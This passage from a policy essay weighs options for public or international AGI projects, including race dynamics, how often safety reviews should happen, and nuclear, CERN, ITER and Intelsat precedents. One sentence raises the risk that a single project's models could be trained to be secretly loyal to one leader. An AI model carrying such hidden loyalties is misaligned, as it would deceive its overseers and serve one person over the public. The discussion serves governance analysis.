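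The delay shows that a leading company can slow down before an accident happens, but only briefly if it acts alone. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but he considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland wants companies to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. If he is right, even a laboratory with full authority to stop its own work could not gain enough time by pausing.

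### Whether a safer competitor makes the race safer

Supporters of a public laboratory often say it would set an example. Amodei makes the same argument for Anthropic, and calls this a race to the top. When a recruit joins because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this works to some extent, but objects that Anthropic has to race to superintelligence in order to lead on safety, and so draws others into both races.

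This objection applies to CFG's claim that Europe needs frontier models of its own to have a say in how people build them. A model of technology races in Hatz's review suggests that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and that better safety methods can sometimes increase the risk by encouraging developers to use immature systems sooner. If so, a public laboratory that caught up with the companies might increase the danger, while one that stayed behind would do less harm but have less influence.

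Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, a large Western project presented as a way to beat China could help start the race used to justify it. A safety project is much less likely to provoke a race, because it can publish its results and has no lead to protect.

### Reviews that come too late

The HBP's two-year grants were too short for planning and people's careers, but two years is a long time between safety checks on an AI laboratory. Four years ago, or two such grants, AI could hardly produce one sensible line of a program, and now it does most of the programming at the leading AI companies, as Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

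METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, after examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If the pace kept doubling every year, a laboratory would make (2^T − 1)/ln 2 years' worth of progress at its starting pace in T years. That is about 4.3 years' worth in two years and 10 in three. More than half of the three-year total would come in the final year, so a panel that arrived after three years would mostly be examining work less than a year old.

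A single estimate for one company is weak evidence of a lasting trend, and chips or electricity may run short. But a review system should work whether or not the trend continues. It could require a safety review before each large training run and each new use of a model, regardless of how recent the last review was.

Frequent safety reviews would conflict with the HBP's lesson about short grants only if the same reviews also decided the funding. The HBP's scientists had to defend their jobs and their results at the same time. An AGI project could receive ten years of guaranteed funding and still have a safety review every three months. A bad review would stop the training run but leave everyone employed, so staff would have less reason to hide a problem.

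### The case for one project

Belfield proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and the AI companies would carry out all their frontier training. It would start with a small pilot, grow if the pilot went well, take in the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with rival states. He argues that it would be safer, more secure and more legitimate than a project run by one company or one country. The allies would get a say and access to advanced chips. Unlike the HBP, the partnership would have to show results before it received most of its money.

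Sharing also saves scarce expertise. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) points out that separate organisations each have to hire their own machine learning specialists, and that poorer countries can't afford to take part in all of them. The paper is about bodies that set rules, but a dozen small safety laboratories would also compete for the same specialists.

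The simplest argument for a single project is that companies inside it can't race each other. Their researchers could share safety work without helping a competitor, and one decision could stop everyone in the project.

### The case against it

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson conclude in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that merging the West's AGI efforts would "probably" do more harm than good, though they are very uncertain. They accept that a merger would reduce racing between Western companies. But regulation could also reduce it, and competitors have some useful incentives, such as to expose one another's failures.

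A joint Western project could make competition with China either safer or more dangerous. By pooling their chips, Western countries might build a longer lead and use it to pause when the danger was greatest. But China might respond by pooling its own chips and trying harder to steal the model. And if leaders had created the project to beat China, they would find it politically difficult to pause while they were winning.

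The main worry about a single AGI project is that it would concentrate power. If there were several developers, experts elsewhere would understand the technology and could expose a government that tried to misuse it. A single project would have fewer such experts outside it, so someone could more easily train its models to be secretly loyal to one leader. The project's founders could promise to sell access widely and accept checks on their power. Competing companies have to sell access to survive, but a monopoly could break those promises once it was strong enough to ignore complaints.

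A single project could also pick the wrong method, as many neuroscientists thought the HBP had. Having several teams within the project would help, and MICrONS had three. But the project's managers would still choose which ideas got chips, and the teams might compete with each other for them. Spreading the teams across separate laboratories would protect their independence better but give thieves more places to attack.

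Cihon and colleagues add that the public failure of a flagship AI institution could ruin the chances of better proposals for years. A central body can also be easier for companies to influence, because they have only one place to lobby. These problems depend on the institution's design. Cihon and colleagues suggest adding members and tasks gradually, or having the institution expire unless its members renew it.

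Hadshar and Davidson have the stronger case for now, because nobody has shown what would make a very powerful project follow its own rules. Their objections apply mostly to building AGI. Governments could still share safety tests, incident reports and inspectors without giving anyone a monopoly.

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill looks for a compromise in Intelsat, an organisation the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. A Forethought podcast describes the model as treating AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon or a science project. Intelsat gave members votes in line with their investment and use, so the United States could join without giving up control, and its partners got a service they wanted within a year. But the Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival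 network in 1971. Control of a superintelligence would also be much more dangerous than control of a satellite company, where the investor with the most votes could raise prices.

### Nuclear precedents

Many scholars think nuclear weapons are a better guide to AGI than ordinary research projects, because succeeding at building either one is dangerous. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. An international authority would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work, much as MAGIC would for advanced AI. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. According to Hatz's review, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw it as a way to preserve American dominance, and they expect rivals to reject any AI scheme that locks in one country's lead.

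The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was more successful. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that it became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading, and they see no comparable shared understanding about AI. The treaty therefore gives some reason to hope that governments can reach an agreement on AI, but not to expect one soon.

Hatz collects objections to the nuclear comparison from critics, who say that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, and is mostly in private hands. Experts also disagree more about its risks. Belfield answers part of this by comparing hardware suppliers. Each nuclear product on the main export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Governments may therefore be able to control chips more easily than they controlled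 nuclear equipment. He admits that controlling chips would be less useful if researchers found ways to train dangerous models with far fewer of them.

Hatz defends the comparison by arguing that differences can be informative, because planners also learn something when they find that a successful nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI.

### Particle physics and fusion

Some people who want an international AI safety laboratory see CERN as a model. Chatham House, a London think tank, notes that CERN's system of one vote per member makes it harder for one country to take over. An AI safety laboratory could produce tests and auditing tools that companies have little reason to provide for everyone. But like Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project, it would depend on companies for access to the best models and might draw safety researchers away from those companies. Its researchers may also have to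 agree on human values, which CERN's physicists don't need to do to measure a particle.

The ITER fusion project is a precedent for cooperation between rivals. It grew out of a 1985 meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, and its members now include the United States, China, Russia and the EU. They have remained members even during Russia's war in Ukraine.

ITER's members, however, could tolerate delays because no company was about to start selling fusion power. In 2006 they expected the reactor to start in about ten years, and in 2024 its managers put the start of research at 2034. The members also share the know-how the project produces, which is sensible for a power station. But an AGI project that gave every member a working copy of its model would create several new owners of a dangerous system. ITER is a better guide to publishing safety methods than to building the system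 itself.

### Rules without a laboratory

Britain is trying to get governments to agree on AI safety rules without building AI together. It takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027, and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers report risks and incidents, independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and the technology serves the public and is kept from those who would misuse it. The AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Britain is offering to help other countries with testing.

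The compact, like an inspectorate, would avoid most of the HBP's troubles and could cover the leading companies. Its enforcement is weak because nothing announced so far would let an inspector stop a training run. Independent experts can also check only what their tests can measure.

An AGI project also needs the right members. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain must get both the United States and China on board. The American government has rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI, as Deccan Herald reported after the 2025 G20 summit. G20 Research Group's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) concentrates on productivity and industry. But according to Amodei, the White House has since agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so it may accept cooperation that leaves national governments in charge.

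Britain will probably have to choose between a compact with many members and one with strict rules, since Cihon and colleagues argue that international agreements can seldom have both. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States, which later left, could join. The stricter Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. A mild compact in 2027 could still be useful if it required developers to report incidents, because governments would then have some shared evidence for negotiating stronger rules.
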